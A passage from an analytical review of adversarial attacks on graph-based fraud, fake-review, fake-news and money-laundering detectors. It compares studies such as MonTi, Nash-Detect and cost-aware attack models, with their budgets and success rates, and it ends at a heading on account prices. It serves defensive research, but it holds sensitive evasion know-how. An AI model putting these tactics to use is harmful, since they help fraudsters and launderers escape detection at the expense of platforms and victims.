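| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Links | 3,865,058 | 3,846,910 | 912,833 |
| Average gang size in the test data | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average number of new nodes per attack | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average number of new links per attack | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

The budget depends on how well connected the gang is. If $B$ is the number of gang members plus their direct neighbours, and $\bar B$ is the average of $B$ over all gangs, the gang may add

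$$\Delta=\max\big(\lfloor \rho\,\min(B,\bar B)+0.5\rfloor,\ 1\big)$$

new nodes. The share $\rho$ is 5% for news and reviews and 20% for insurance. A review gang with $B=300$ can therefore add 15 reviews. On average, each new node may have as many links as the gang's own nodes, up to a limit of 10% of the graph's average for news and 50% for the other two.

Most earlier injection attacks add one node at a time and give each the same number of links. MonTi designs all the new nodes together, in four steps:

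1. It ranks the nodes within two links of the gang and keeps at most 128 as possible neighbours for the new nodes.
2. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, processes the gang, these candidates and the new nodes together.
3. From the result, MonTi produces the features of every new node and a score for every link it could have.
4. Each new node gets one link to a gang member. The remaining links go to the pairs with the highest scores, so some new nodes may end up with many more links than others.

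Choi and colleagues train MonTi against the surrogate to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\max\big(s_t^{\text{fraud}}-s_t^{\text{honest}},\,0\big),$$

where $T$ is the gang and the two scores are the model's for each label. Once a member passes as honest, its term is zero, so the attack gains nothing by making it look more honest still.

The table shows the percentage of gang members that three fraud detectors labelled as honest before and after the attack. The surrogate was an ordinary GCN.

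| Detector | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

The highest miss rate was 94.2%, but PC-GNN already missed 59.1% without any attack. The increases range from under two percentage points to about 40. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN choose which neighbours to use by how similar they are, while GAGA groups a node's neighbours by their known labels. GAGA treats the gang's new nodes as unlabelled, which Choi and colleagues think limits those nodes' influence.

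Designing a detector for fraud seems to protect it most on the insurance graph, where MonTi raised an ordinary GCN's error from 27.7% to 99.5%. The three fraud detectors' error rose by only 4 to 19 points, even when the gang's surrogate was the same type as the detector. A matching surrogate didn't always help the attack. On YelpChi, a CARE-GNN surrogate raised CARE-GNN's error only to 31.9%, far less than a GCN surrogate did.

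The attack on GAGA also depends heavily on the attacker's freedom to invent features. On GossipCop-S, the full method raised GAGA's error from 21.7% to 43.7%, but when the new articles copied their features from existing ones, the error rose only to 25.7%. CARE-GNN's error still rose to 78.2% with copied features.

### What it takes to add one node

In these graphs, the gang can't choose a new node's links one by one. The nodes in YelpChi are reviews, not accounts, and two reviews are linked if the same user wrote them, or if they concern the same product and have either the same star rating or the same month. A spammer chooses the account, product, rating and date, and these determine the links. If a restaurant received 60 other reviews this month, a new review is linked to all 60. MonTi places about 83 links per new review individually, and many of the resulting patterns are probably impossible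 on Yelp.

The news graph links two articles when several users have tweeted both, so an attacker who adds an article with 45 links needs accounts that tweet it and the 45 other articles. As with the Amazon products, the budget does not count those accounts.

This objection applies less to the results for small gangs. On GossipCop-S, a gang with ten or fewer nodes and neighbours combined can add only one article, and the budget rule allows that article at most nine links. Even so, GAGA's error for these gangs rose from 16.4% to 28.0%, and CARE-GNN's from 48.0% to 58.7%. For gangs with more than 1,000 nodes and neighbours combined, GAGA's error rose from 28.7% to 56.1%, and CARE-GNN's from 55.0% to 98.7%. Choi and colleagues see this as evidence that large gangs are more dangerous. That may be right, but each large gang could also add at least 50 articles, so the test does not separate the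 effect of gang size from that of budget.

### Success measured in a merchant's revenue

A merchant who pays for fake reviews cares little how many the platform catches if the remaining ones bring in customers. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, therefore measure an attack by its effect on revenue. They use a formula from earlier research on Yelp:

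$$f(v)=1+0.035\,\big(\bar r_v-\bar r\big)+0.036\,\bar e_v.$$

Here $\bar r_v$ is merchant $v$'s average rating, $\bar r$ is the average rating across the site, and $\bar e_v$ is the merchant's average rating from "elite" accounts. Yelp gives elite status to people who often post good reviews, then shows their reviews to more customers and gives those reviews more weight. Dou and colleagues define the practical effect of an attack as $f(v)$ after the attack and the platform's clean-up, minus $f(v)$ before the attack.

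The spammer can only add reviews, and only from accounts it controls. In the smallest of three tests, it posts 450 five-star reviews for 30 merchants in one day, using either 100 established accounts or 450 new ones that post a single review each. The data did not show which accounts had elite status, so Dou and colleagues treated any account with more than ten reviews as elite. They gave the spammer the 100 least suspicious-looking honest accounts in this group, a better selection than a buyer of accounts could expect.

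None of the five detectors in these tests is a graph neural network, though four use the graph. One is FRAUDAR, by Hooi and colleagues, which looks for unusually dense groups of accounts and products. In each test, the platform deletes the 1% of reviews that the detector ranks as most suspicious, roughly 600 reviews, which is more than the spammer posted.

With new accounts, the practical effect was between 0.53 and 0.59, depending on the detector. With established accounts, it was about 4.9 in almost every case. Only FRAUDAR clearly reduced it, to 1.4 for one posting strategy and 3.1 for another, but it hardly affected the other two. Under the formula, no merchant can gain more than about 0.32, so these figures must be totals for the 30 merchants. On average, each gained about 0.16 with established accounts and 0.02 with new ones, compared with a baseline of 1.

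Part of this eightfold difference comes from the formula. The ordinary rating accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.16, so the average rating from established accounts must have risen by about four stars. A rise that large would be nearly impossible unless many merchants had no such reviews and the calculation started their average at zero. If a merchant already had three reviews from established accounts averaging four stars, 15 fake ones would raise the average to 4.83 and add only 0.03.

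This may also explain why the practical effect of the fake reviews fell only slightly as most detectors caught more of them, up to 80%. If a merchant has no other reviews from established accounts, a single surviving five-star review is enough for the full gain. Dou and colleagues attribute the result to new accounts, whose reviews are easy to catch but do little for revenue.

Their defence, Nash-Detect, treats the problem as a game. The spammer chooses a mixture $p$ of five posting strategies, and the platform chooses a mixture $q$ of the five detectors:

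$$\min_q\max_p\sum_{v}\max\{0,\ \mathrm{PE}(v;p,q)\},$$

where $\mathrm{PE}$ is the practical effect and the sum covers the target merchants. In each of 50 rounds, the simulated spammer posts reviews and the platform deletes the most suspicious. The spammer then moves towards the strategies that earned more, and the platform adjusts its detectors, with a higher penalty for missed reviews that raised revenue more. In this training, the spammer learned to avoid new accounts.

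When the spammer used accounts that had not appeared in training, Nash-Detect limited the spammer's gain more than any single detector did on two of the three datasets. On the third, FRAUDAR did better because more of the spammer's accounts had over 100 reviews and so formed large, dense groups.

A seller can also try to manipulate a recommender system, the model that decides which products to show each customer. In a graph-based recommender, the graph links users to the products they have bought or rated, and the model predicts future links. To promote a product, an attacker could use accounts it controls to buy that product along with others that the intended customers like. The model might then treat the products as similar. A suitable measure of success is how many real customers see the product among their recommendations, because moving from 5,000th to 200th place does not help the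 seller if the site shows only ten products. Choi and colleagues cite earlier attacks on recommenders, but these targeted ordinary GNNs.

### Bots, hybrid accounts and hired people

Dou and colleagues distinguish established from new accounts by their influence but not by their cost. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, consider both. Their graph links Twitter users to the news posts they shared, and a GNN labels each post as real or fake. The attacker controls three kinds of account:

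| Account | How the data represent it | Cost and influence | Accounts, Politifact | Accounts, Gossipcop | New shares per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | User with one share | Low | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborg, run partly by a person and partly by software | User with more than 10 shares | Moderate | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Hired person | User with more than 20 shares, all of real news | High | 20 | 100 | 5 |

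The fact-checking sites Politifact and Gossipcop supplied the labels. The experiment represents costs only by the number of accounts and assigns no prices.

Wang and colleagues let the attacker add shares but not delete any, because the platform may keep a record of a share even after the user removes it. In a direct attack, an account with a respectable history shares the fake post. In an indirect attack, an account that has already shared the fake post then shares real news. The GNN considers the account's other posts, so the fake post looks more like real news. Wang and colleagues focus on indirect attacks, which they consider harder to notice.

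The attacker knows the whole graph, its labels and the type of GNN, but not the model's parameters. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate program for each kind of account, and the programs share a reward when the target's label changes. The table shows the percentage of fake posts that the detector labelled as real after an indirect attack. GraphSAGE is a GNN that combines a node's own vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors.

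| Accounts used | Politifact, GAT | Politifact, GCN | Politifact, GraphSAGE | Gossipcop, GAT | Gossipcop, GCN | Gossipcop, GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random accounts and shares | 14 | 45 | 13 | 6 | 28 | 25 |
| Bots | 17 | 82 | 16 | 14 | 45 | 23 |
| Cyborgs | 15 | 91 | 18 | 18 | 52 | 32 |
| Hired people | 8 | 86 | 13 | 16 | 42 | 28 |
| All three | 33 | 92 | 28 | 21 | 64 | 36 |

These rates appear to include posts that the detector would have got wrong without an attack. The GAT was 86% accurate on Politifact, so the 14% for random shares may consist entirely of its ordinary errors. The GCN was far more vulnerable than the other two models, which fits the earlier finding that the choice of model can matter more than the choice of attack.

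The attacker that used all three kinds of account together did best. It also had more accounts than the others, so the advantage doesn't necessarily come from coordination.

Wang and colleagues conclude that hired people do more damage than the other two kinds for the same budget. The table allows a rough estimate of how much more a hired person is worth than a bot, if each single-type attack used the full number of accounts allowed. On Gossipcop, 100 hired people achieved about as much as 1,000 bots, so hiring people would make sense only if each cost less than ten times as much as a bot. On Politifact, 20 hired people did slightly better than 100 bots against the GCN but worse against the other two models, so the break-even price there would be roughly five times that of a bot, or less.

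Popular posts were much harder to protect from detection. In a separate test with hired people, the attack on the GCN succeeded for 30% of fake Politifact posts with fewer than ten shares but only 6% of those with 100 or more. On Gossipcop, the rate fell from 22% to 2%. Someone spreading false news presumably cares most about widely shared posts, so the average success rate overstates how useful the attack is to them.

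### Rerouting illicit payments

*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) tests two attackers who both know the model's parameters, the whole graph and all the labels. One can redirect any payment on the network, while the other can redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts involved in crime.

A multigraph keeps every payment between the same two accounts as a separate edge, which matters because the amount and timing of each payment can reveal laundering. The usual table $A$, with one entry per pair of accounts, would merge these payments, so Heijmans and colleagues use a table with one column per payment, with −1 for the sender and 1 for the receiver.

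To find the most harmful changes with gradients, they replace the receiver of payment $j$ with a set of probabilities:

$$\hat B_{ij}=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } i \text{ is the sender}\\ 1-p_j & \text{if } i \text{ is the original receiver}\\ p_jQ_{ji} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of redirecting the payment, and $Q_{ji}$ is the probability that a redirected payment goes to account $i$. If $p_j$ is 0.4 and $Q_{ji}$ is 0.5, the original receiver keeps a weight of 0.6 and account $i$ gets 0.2. The attack, a version of PR-BCD from the 2026 benchmark, adjusts these probabilities to do more damage. It then draws 50 sets of redirected payments and keeps the set that harms the detector most. The senders, amounts and times don't change.

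The main tests use synthetic payment data from IBM. The smaller of the two graphs has 515,088 accounts and about 5.1 million payments, of which 0.1% are illicit. Heijmans and colleagues measure the damage by PR-AUC, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged payments that are illicit) with recall (the share of illicit payments that the model flags) over all thresholds.

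When the attacker redirected half of the illicit payments among criminal accounts, the PR-AUC of the main model fell by up to a fifth, and that of a second type of model fell by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the other. When the attacker redirected 5% or less, the main model's PR-AUC fell by less than 5%. Redirecting the same number of illicit payments at random did much less harm.

The attacker with access to every payment reduced PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset, by redirecting 10% of all payments. This larger drop can't be attributed to the wider access alone, because the budgets are very different. In the smaller graph's test data, the restricted attacker's budget of half the illicit payments is about 800 payments, while 10% of all payments is roughly 86,000, over 100 times as many. The smallest unrestricted budget, 0.5%, is still about 4,300. Heijmans and colleagues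 warn that the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Skill also matters less with so many changes, since random redirection alone reduced PR-AUC by 19% to 64%.

The restricted attacker is still more powerful than a typical launderer. Heijmans and colleagues count an account as criminal if it ever sends or receives an illicit payment, which gives the attacker 6,357 possible receivers in the smaller graph. This treats all launderers in the data as one organisation that can also enlist anyone who ever received illicit money, perhaps unknowingly.

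Heijmans and colleagues say that their full-knowledge setting establishes an upper bound on vulnerability. That reasonably describes what the attacker knows, but the losses they measured are not a strict upper limit, and neither were Nettack's. A launderer can also split a payment into smaller ones, which this attack does not allow.

Heijmans and colleagues made the detector much more robust by training it on graphs that the restricted attacker had altered. After training with 20% of illicit payments redirected, the detector lost about as little performance when the attacker redirected 50% as the original model had lost under random redirection. The training changed the detector's PR-AUC without an attack by at most 1.3 percentage points.

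### How much the restrictions cost the attacker

None of these four studies keeps the graph, the detector and the number of changes the same while varying only what the attacker may change, so they can't show how much a restriction reduces the damage. Their measures of success also can't be converted into one another.

| Study | What the attacker adds or changes | Measure of success | Main results |
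|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | New articles, reviews or claims | Gang members who pass as honest | Up by 2 to 40 percentage points against fraud detectors |
| Dou and colleagues | Reviews from controlled accounts | Estimated revenue | Usually up by about 0.16 per merchant with established accounts, 0.02 with new ones |
| Wang and colleagues | Shares by controlled accounts | Fake posts labelled as real | 21% to 92% after the attack, with no rate for the same posts before it |
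| Heijmans and colleagues | Receivers of illicit payments | PR-AUC | Down by up to a fifth for the main model |

Comparing Nettack's drop of 89 percentage points with the one-fifth fall in PR-AUC doesn't show that realistic limits remove most of the danger. Nettack altered the surroundings of one chosen paper at a time, while the launderer tried to hide hundreds of payments at once. The number of extra payments that would get through also can't be worked out from the drop in PR-AUC alone, because it depends on the threshold the bank uses.

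Measuring an attack against a goal specific to the application can make it look stronger or weaker. For fake reviews, the harm to the platform was greater than the detection rate suggested, because a few reviews from established accounts produced most of the gain. For fake news, the harm was probably smaller than the success rate suggested, because the attack rarely worked on widely shared posts. For payments, whether the attack looks stronger or weaker may depend on the amounts transferred. PR-AUC counts a missed $50 transfer the same as a missed $50,000 transfer, though a launderer would let many $50 transfers be caught to protect one of $50,000.

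The payment data would allow a fairer test of access. Researchers could let each attacker redirect 800 payments. One could choose any payment and any receiver, while the other could redirect only illicit payments, and only to criminal accounts. If both pursued the same goal against the same detector, the difference in damage would come from access alone.

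## Models that put a price on each change to the graph

Giving two attackers 800 changes each is a fair way to compare their levels of access only if every change costs the same. On a marketplace, a fraudster can post reviews from their own fake buyers for almost nothing, but to get a review from an honest buyer's account they have to bribe the buyer or steal the password.

Testing only against attackers limited by number of edges can also lead an operator to protect the wrong links. Suppose one link raises a fraudster's "genuine" score by 0.6 and costs 10 units, while many others each raise it by 0.1 and cost 1 unit. An attacker limited to one link takes the first, but an attacker with a budget of 10 units takes ten of the cheaper links and raises the score by 1.0.

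### Prices that depend on who controls the accounts

Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, look for the cheapest attack that succeeds. Let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker changes the link between accounts $u$ and $v$, and let $C_{uv}$ be the price of that change. The attacker solves

$$\min_B\sum_{u<v}B_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{so that every target passes as normal and}\quad\sum_vB_{uv}\le K.$$

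The limit of $K$ changes per account reflects the caps that social networks often put on a user's number of friends.

The attack targets an older type of detector than a GNN, one that passes suspicion scores along the graph's links. Known fraudsters start with a positive score, known normal accounts with a negative one and everyone else with zero. The detector then repeatedly recalculates each account's score as its starting score plus a fraction $w$ of its neighbours' current scores. An account whose final score is below zero counts as normal.

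Solving the problem exactly would take too long, so Wang and Gong allow fractional changes during the search and consider only links that touch a target. They also replace the strict condition with a penalty on the targets' scores $p_u$:

$$\min_B\ \sum_{u,v}B_{uv}C_{uv}+\lambda\sum_{u\ \text{target}}p_u.$$

A new link to account $v$ changes the target's score by about $w\,p_v$, so the link is worth buying if $-\lambda w\,p_v$ exceeds its price. In the tests with the widest range of prices, $\lambda$ was 10,000 and $w$ was 0.01. With these values, a link to a normal account with a score of −0.5 was worth 50 units, so the attacker would pay 10 units for it but not 100.

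Wang and Gong compared three price lists:

- **Equal:** every change costs 1.
- **Uniform:** each pair of accounts has a random price between 1 and 10.
- **Categorical:** a change costs 1 between two fraudulent accounts, 10 between a fraudulent account and one of 100 compromised normal accounts, and 100 between a fraudulent account and any other normal account.

The attacker had 100 targets and could change up to 20 links at each. Three of the graphs contain artificial fraudsters, which are copies of the normal accounts. The fourth is a Twitter graph of 21 million users, in which the fraudsters are accounts that Twitter had suspended. Without an attack, the detector caught every target. The table shows the percentage of targets it missed after an attack on a connected group, and the average price per change.

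| Graph | Missed, equal | Missed, uniform | Missed, categorical | Average price, uniform | Average price, categorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 94 | 94 | 68 | 1.1 | 13.1 |
| Enron (email) | 100 | 99 | 92 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Epinions (reviewers) | 99 | 94 | 88 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Twitter | 88 | 86 | 85 | 1.6 | 15.1 |

Uniform prices hardly protected the targets. The average price was 5.5, but the attacker had thousands of links to choose from and paid less than 2 per link. Categorical prices protected the targets more, especially on Facebook, because no link to a normal account had a low price. The attack still worked on most targets. The totals imply that at most about one change in seven involved a normal account that the attacker had not compromised. If an attacker has 100 hijacked accounts and can make nearly 2,000 changes, it can therefore do great damage to this detector while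 working almost entirely through those accounts and its own.

The prices affected which links the attack changed much more than how much damage it did. On Facebook, only 72 of the more than 1,900 changes made under categorical prices also appeared in the attack with equal prices, and on Enron none did.

Wang and Gong also ran a GCN on the changed Facebook graph. The GCN missed 5% of the targets before the attack, 54% after the attack with equal prices and 45% after the attack with categorical prices. Nettack, which was designed for GCNs, made it miss 64% with equal prices and the same number of changes.

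The experiment did not cap the total cost. On Facebook, the attacker spent 1,980 units under equal prices and 25,349 under categorical prices, where the attack also worked less well. Whether a real attacker would spend that much depends on what a unit is worth, and Wang and Gong stress that their cost values may have no real-world meaning.

### Prices on accounts, and another use of "cost aware"

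In *Value at Adversarial Risk*, Liao, Fu and colleagues (2024) assign costs to nodes instead of pairs of nodes. Their attacker has a cost budget, and their defence learns a suitable security level for each node. This is a two-level problem, like Metattack's. They report that their defence outperformed earlier ones on four real-world datasets. A cost per node suits a platform where some accounts are harder to break into than others, but it doesn't distinguish between the different actions an attacker can take with a compromised account.

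*Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks* (Han, Lai and colleagues, 2023) uses "cost aware" to mean using a fixed budget efficiently, not putting a price on each change. The attacker can change 5% or 10% of the edges, and every edge counts equally. Han, Lai and colleagues noticed that Metattack wastes changes on nodes that the model already mislabels or classifies very confidently, so their version gives more weight to nodes near the boundary between two labels. On Cora, with 5% of the edges changed, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 84.6% to 67.0%, while ordinary Metattack lowered it to 76.6%. The study doesn't estimate what the changes would cost in practice.

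### Separate prices for adding and removing links

For simplicity, Wang and Gong set the same price for adding a link as for removing it. On a real platform, the two prices can differ greatly, by an amount that depends on the kind of link. A reviewer can easily post about a popular restaurant, but can't avoid being linked to that restaurant's other reviewers. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, a preprint by Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), therefore gives each relation $r$ a price $c_r^+$ for adding a link and a price $c_r^-$ for removing one.

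In their model, the operator trains the detector on a clean graph. Each fraudulent node then changes its own links, so this is an evasion attack. If the node adds $b_r$ links in relation $r$ and removes $k_r$ links to accomplices, its possible attacks form the set

$$\Theta_B(c)=\Big\{(b,k)\ge 0:\ \sum_r\big(c_r^+b_r+c_r^-k_r\big)\le B,\quad k_r\le K_r\Big\},$$

where $B$ is the node's budget and $K_r$ is its number of accomplices in relation $r$. Doubling every price and the budget leaves the set unchanged, so only the ratio of prices to budget matters.

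On YelpChi, the graph of Yelp reviews, one of their price lists represents a site where identities are easy to obtain. Adding a link between two reviews by the same user costs 2, and removing one costs 0.5. Adding a link between reviews of the same product in the same month costs 1, and removing one costs 4. With a budget of 2 for a fraudulent review, an attacker could add one same-user link, remove four, or remove two and add one same-month link, but couldn't remove a same-month link. The second list represents a site that verifies identities. Adding or removing a same-user link there costs 25, so even a budget of 20 allows no change to these links.

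An attacker can remove links in these graphs without erasing a platform's records, because the links come from behaviour and the attacker can change what it does next. A spammer avoids same-user links by posting each review from a fresh account, and a card fraudster avoids same-card links by using a new card each time. Deletion is therefore far more plausible here than in the citation experiments.

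### The trust trap

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim compare each graph detector with a version of the same model that uses only the nodes' features. They measure both by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random fraudulent node a higher fraud score than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every fraudulent node gets a lower fraud score than every honest node.

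Let $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ be the graph detector's advantage in AUC on clean data, and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}(B,c)$ its advantage under the worst attack that the budget allows. The detector is in a trust trap if

$$\Delta_{\text{clean}}>0\ge\Delta_{\text{rob}}(B,c).$$

An operator who compared the two models only on clean data would choose the graph detector. Under attack, it would do no better than the simpler model and often much worse. The trap threshold is the smallest budget at which this happens.

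The next table compares a neural network that ignores links with a GCN that has separate weights for each relation. The graphs other than YelpChi contain Amazon reviewers, Chinese listed companies, simulated card payments and workers on a crowdsourcing site. The last two columns show the GCN's AUC under attack.

| Graph | No links | GCN, clean | Cheap identities, budget 2 | Costly identities, budget 20 |
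|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 0.836 | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| Amazon | 0.975 | 0.976 | 0.739 | 0.594 |
| Companies | 0.715 | 0.631 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Card payments | 0.788 | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.143 |
| Crowd workers | 0.740 | 0.811 | 0.649 | 0.648 |

The two attacks on the crowd workers' graph give almost the same result because the budget allows exactly two changes in each. The graph has one relation, and a change costs 1 unit in the first attack and 8 in the second.

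Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested six kinds of graph detector on five real graphs, with three combinations of prices and budget, and found a trust trap in 58 of the 90 settings. In each of these, a detector trained on clean data did better than its graph-free version before the attack and worse afterwards. There were no traps on the company graph, because links gave no detector an advantage there even before the attack. If settings without that initial advantage are also counted, the graph detector did worse than its graph-free version after the attack in 88 of the 90.

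These attackers are strong. They know the detector, their accomplices and which labelled nodes are honest. Each fraudulent node in the test set also has its own budget, which makes more than 2,600 budgets in total on YelpChi. The comparison includes no attack on the graph-free detectors, although a fraudster could change some features too.

The objection to MonTi also applies here, because a reviewer can't choose links one by one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim therefore ran another test on YelpChi. The attacker changed a review's account, star rating or date, and the researchers rebuilt all the resulting links. When identities were cheap, these changes also trapped the GCN and a detector made of decision trees.

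### Working out a trap threshold

The effect of a price is easiest to see in Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's base case, an artificial graph with three relations. On average, a fraudulent account has four identity links, 80% of them to other fraudsters; ten behaviour links, 55% of them to fraudsters; and 30 links in a third, denser relation, 25% of them to fraudsters. The detector computes a weighted sum of the account's own feature and the averages of its neighbours' features, using the weights that work best on clean data.

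Adding or removing an identity link costs $c_{\text{id}}$. The other prices are fixed, and adding a behaviour link costs 2. For low values of $c_{\text{id}}$, the cheapest way to trap the detector is to remove all $0.8\times4=3.2$ identity links to accomplices and add about 0.72 behaviour links. The fractions arise because the model works with averages. The threshold is

$$B_{\text{trap}}=3.2\,c_{\text{id}}+1.45.$$

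The total is 4.65 at an identity price of 1 and 17.45 at a price of 5. The formula holds until the total reaches 30.4. Beyond that point, the attacker gets a lower total by leaving the identity links alone and disguising the account through the other two relations.

| Price of an identity link | Trap threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.05 |
| 1 | 4.65 |
| 5 | 17.45 |
| 9 | 30.25 |
| 16 | 30.4 |

Raising the price from 1 to 5 makes the attack almost four times as expensive. Raising it from 9 to 16 has almost no effect, because the attacker switches to another method. A platform that kept tightening its identity checks after the price reached 9 would spend more for almost no extra protection, at least against this attack.

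The attacker spends most of the money on removing links. The detector recognises fraudsters largely by their links to each other, so removing those links helps the attacker more than adding honest-looking ones. Experiments that only let the attacker add links would miss this strategy.

### Exposure per unit of cost

With many relations, an operator needs a quicker way to find the weak one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim calculate how far one unit of spending can move a node's score through each relation, which they call the relation's exposure. For a GNN layer that averages over a node's $d_r$ neighbours in relation $r$, the exposure to added links is at most

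$$\frac{\Lambda\,\lVert W_r\rVert\,D_r}{c_r^+\,(d_r+1)}.$$

$\lVert W_r\rVert$ measures how strongly the model relies on the relation, $D_r$ is how far a new neighbour's features can lie from the current average, and $\Lambda$ is an upper bound on how much the rest of the model can amplify the change.

Suppose the numerator is 1 for two relations. In the first, a link costs 2 and the node has one neighbour, so the exposure is $1/(2\cdot2)=0.25$. In the second, a link costs 1 and the node has 30 neighbours, so the exposure is $1/31\approx0.03$. Exposure is about eight times lower in the second relation, even though its links are cheaper, because the new neighbour is averaged with 30 existing ones. A node with no neighbours in the first relation has an exposure of 0.5, because the added neighbour is the only one in the average.

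In the company graph, 70% to 91% of the fraudulent companies have no links, depending on the relation. The GCN's AUC fell from 0.631 to almost zero under attack.

Exposure also helps in deciding which relation to make harder to manipulate. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim made one relation at a time too expensive to change and recalculated the exact trap threshold of a linear detector. The threshold stayed the same in 85% of these tests because the cheapest attack didn't need that relation. The relation with the highest exposure per unit of cost was the best choice in 15 of 16 cases. The relation with the cheapest links was best in seven, the most informative relation in five, and the relation picked by an exact analysis with equal prices in four.

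YelpChi was the only real graph among the 16 cases. For decision trees, the relation with the highest exposure was the best choice in only two of five graphs, so the rule is much less reliable for nonlinear detectors.

### Ignoring a relation when a node has too few links

Isolated nodes are the main vulnerability, and a simple remedy is to ignore a relation for any node with fewer than $\tau$ links in it. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call this a degree gate. A fraudster with $d_v$ links, where $d_v < \tau$, must add $\tau-d_v$ links to open the gate, at a cost of $c^+(\tau-d_v)$. A fraudster with at least $\tau$ links must remove $d_v-\tau+1$ of them to close the gate and hide its links to accomplices, at a cost of $c^-(d_v-\tau+1)$.

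They prove when a gate helps in a simplified graph where some accounts have no links in the relation and all others have $d$ links. Fraudsters must have a larger share of fraudulent neighbours than honest accounts do. If an attacker can afford $b=\lfloor B/c^+\rfloor$ added links, with $b\ge1$, the other conditions are

$$b<\tau\le d\qquad\text{and}\qquad B<c^-(d-\tau+1).$$

The attacker then can't open the gate for an isolated account or close it for a connected one. $b$ must also be small enough that the added links don't cancel the relation's signal at connected fraudsters. Under these conditions, a linear detector with a gate does better in the worst case than any version that drops the relation or gives it the same weight for every node. If $b\ge\tau$, the gate makes no difference, and if $\tau>d$, a detector with the gate can't do better than one that drops the relation.

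In one test on artificial graphs, half of the accounts had no identity links, the gate required three links, and the attacker had a budget of 2. Removing identity links was too expensive for the attacker. When adding a link cost 1, the attacker could add only two, and the gated detector had an AUC of 0.730 under attack, compared with 0.717 without the relation and 0.712 with the relation but no gate. When adding a link cost 0.5, the attacker could open the gate, and the gated detector's AUC was 0.716.

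Gates rarely helped on realistic data. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested 17 relations, three of them artificial, at ten combinations of prices and budget. Gating clearly helped in 14 of the 170 tests, made no real difference in 134 and did worse in 22. All 14 improvements came from two relations: reviews by the same Yelp user, where 82% of fraudulent reviews have no such link, and simulated payments with the same card. The largest gains in AUC were 0.021 and 0.061. In all 14, opening the gate would have exceeded the attacker's budget. The losses came from choosing a gate that looked good on the validation data but did worse on the test data.

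### What these models can settle without real prices

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim say that their prices are scenarios, not estimates from operational data. The share of settings with a trust trap, 58 of 90, is therefore not an estimate of how many deployed detectors a fraudster could defeat.

Some results still hold without exact prices. A higher price never gives the attacker more options, so a detector that withstands an attack at the lowest plausible prices also withstands it at higher ones. An operator can also solve the threshold formula for the price of an identity link. In the base case, that price must exceed about 2.7 to keep a budget of 10 below the threshold, and about 5.8 for a budget of 20. No identity price is high enough for a budget of 40. With a budget of 20, the operator would have to judge whether one identity link would cost more than about 29% of a fraudster's budget for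 each account. That may be easier than estimating an exact price, but the operator still has to know roughly how much the fraudster would spend and how the prices of the other links compare.

Another way to deal with unknown prices is to try many of them. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim drew random price lists and gave the attacker a budget of 2 or 20. The linear detector was trapped in 95% of the 320 cases in which links had helped it on clean data. This result is weaker than it looks because the lists usually included at least one action priced near the minimum of 0.25, so even the smaller budget paid for about eight changes. On the crowd workers' graph, which has only one relation and therefore two prices, the share was 75% when the prices were independent.

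When the defender's price estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, the detector it chose did worse than the graph-free one in 11 of 40 tests, by up to 0.673 in AUC. These losses occurred because the defender mistook a relation that was cheap to change for an expensive one and kept it. With a very wide safety margin, the defender avoided every such loss but also gave up all the benefit of the graph. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim conclude that an operator with no information about costs should leave the graph out.

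That advice makes sense if an attack is likely and the graph-free model is nearly as good. It is less convincing for a platform whose fraudsters don't adapt to the detector, since ignoring links would reduce accuracy every day to prevent an attack that might never come. On the clean card-payment data, the GCN's advantage was 0.09 in AUC. The choice therefore depends on how often attackers try, as well as on the price of each change.

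Neither Wang and Gong nor Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim set separate prices for obtaining an account and using it. In the categorical price list, the attacker pays 10 units for each link to a compromised account, even though it compromises the account only once. Suppose an established buyer account costs 20 units and each review from it costs 0.1. The first review then costs 20.1 units, but 50 reviews cost 25, or 0.5 each. A fixed price per link would be far too low for an attacker who needs one review and far too high for one who needs 50. If the platform suspends the account after five reviews, the average cost per review rises to 4.1. To set realistic prices, an operator therefore needs to know what accounts cost, which researchers have measured, and how many links each account can create before the platform closes it.

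## What it costs to create, buy or take over user accounts

Reports on the price of fake accounts often mix up three different products, which correspond to the created, bought and compromised accounts described earlier. A phone verification is a one-time code that lets somebody register a new account. A ready-made account has already been registered by a seller, who may have spent years gathering followers for it. Access to a genuine person's account usually means a stolen password or login session.

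### Phone verifications for new accounts

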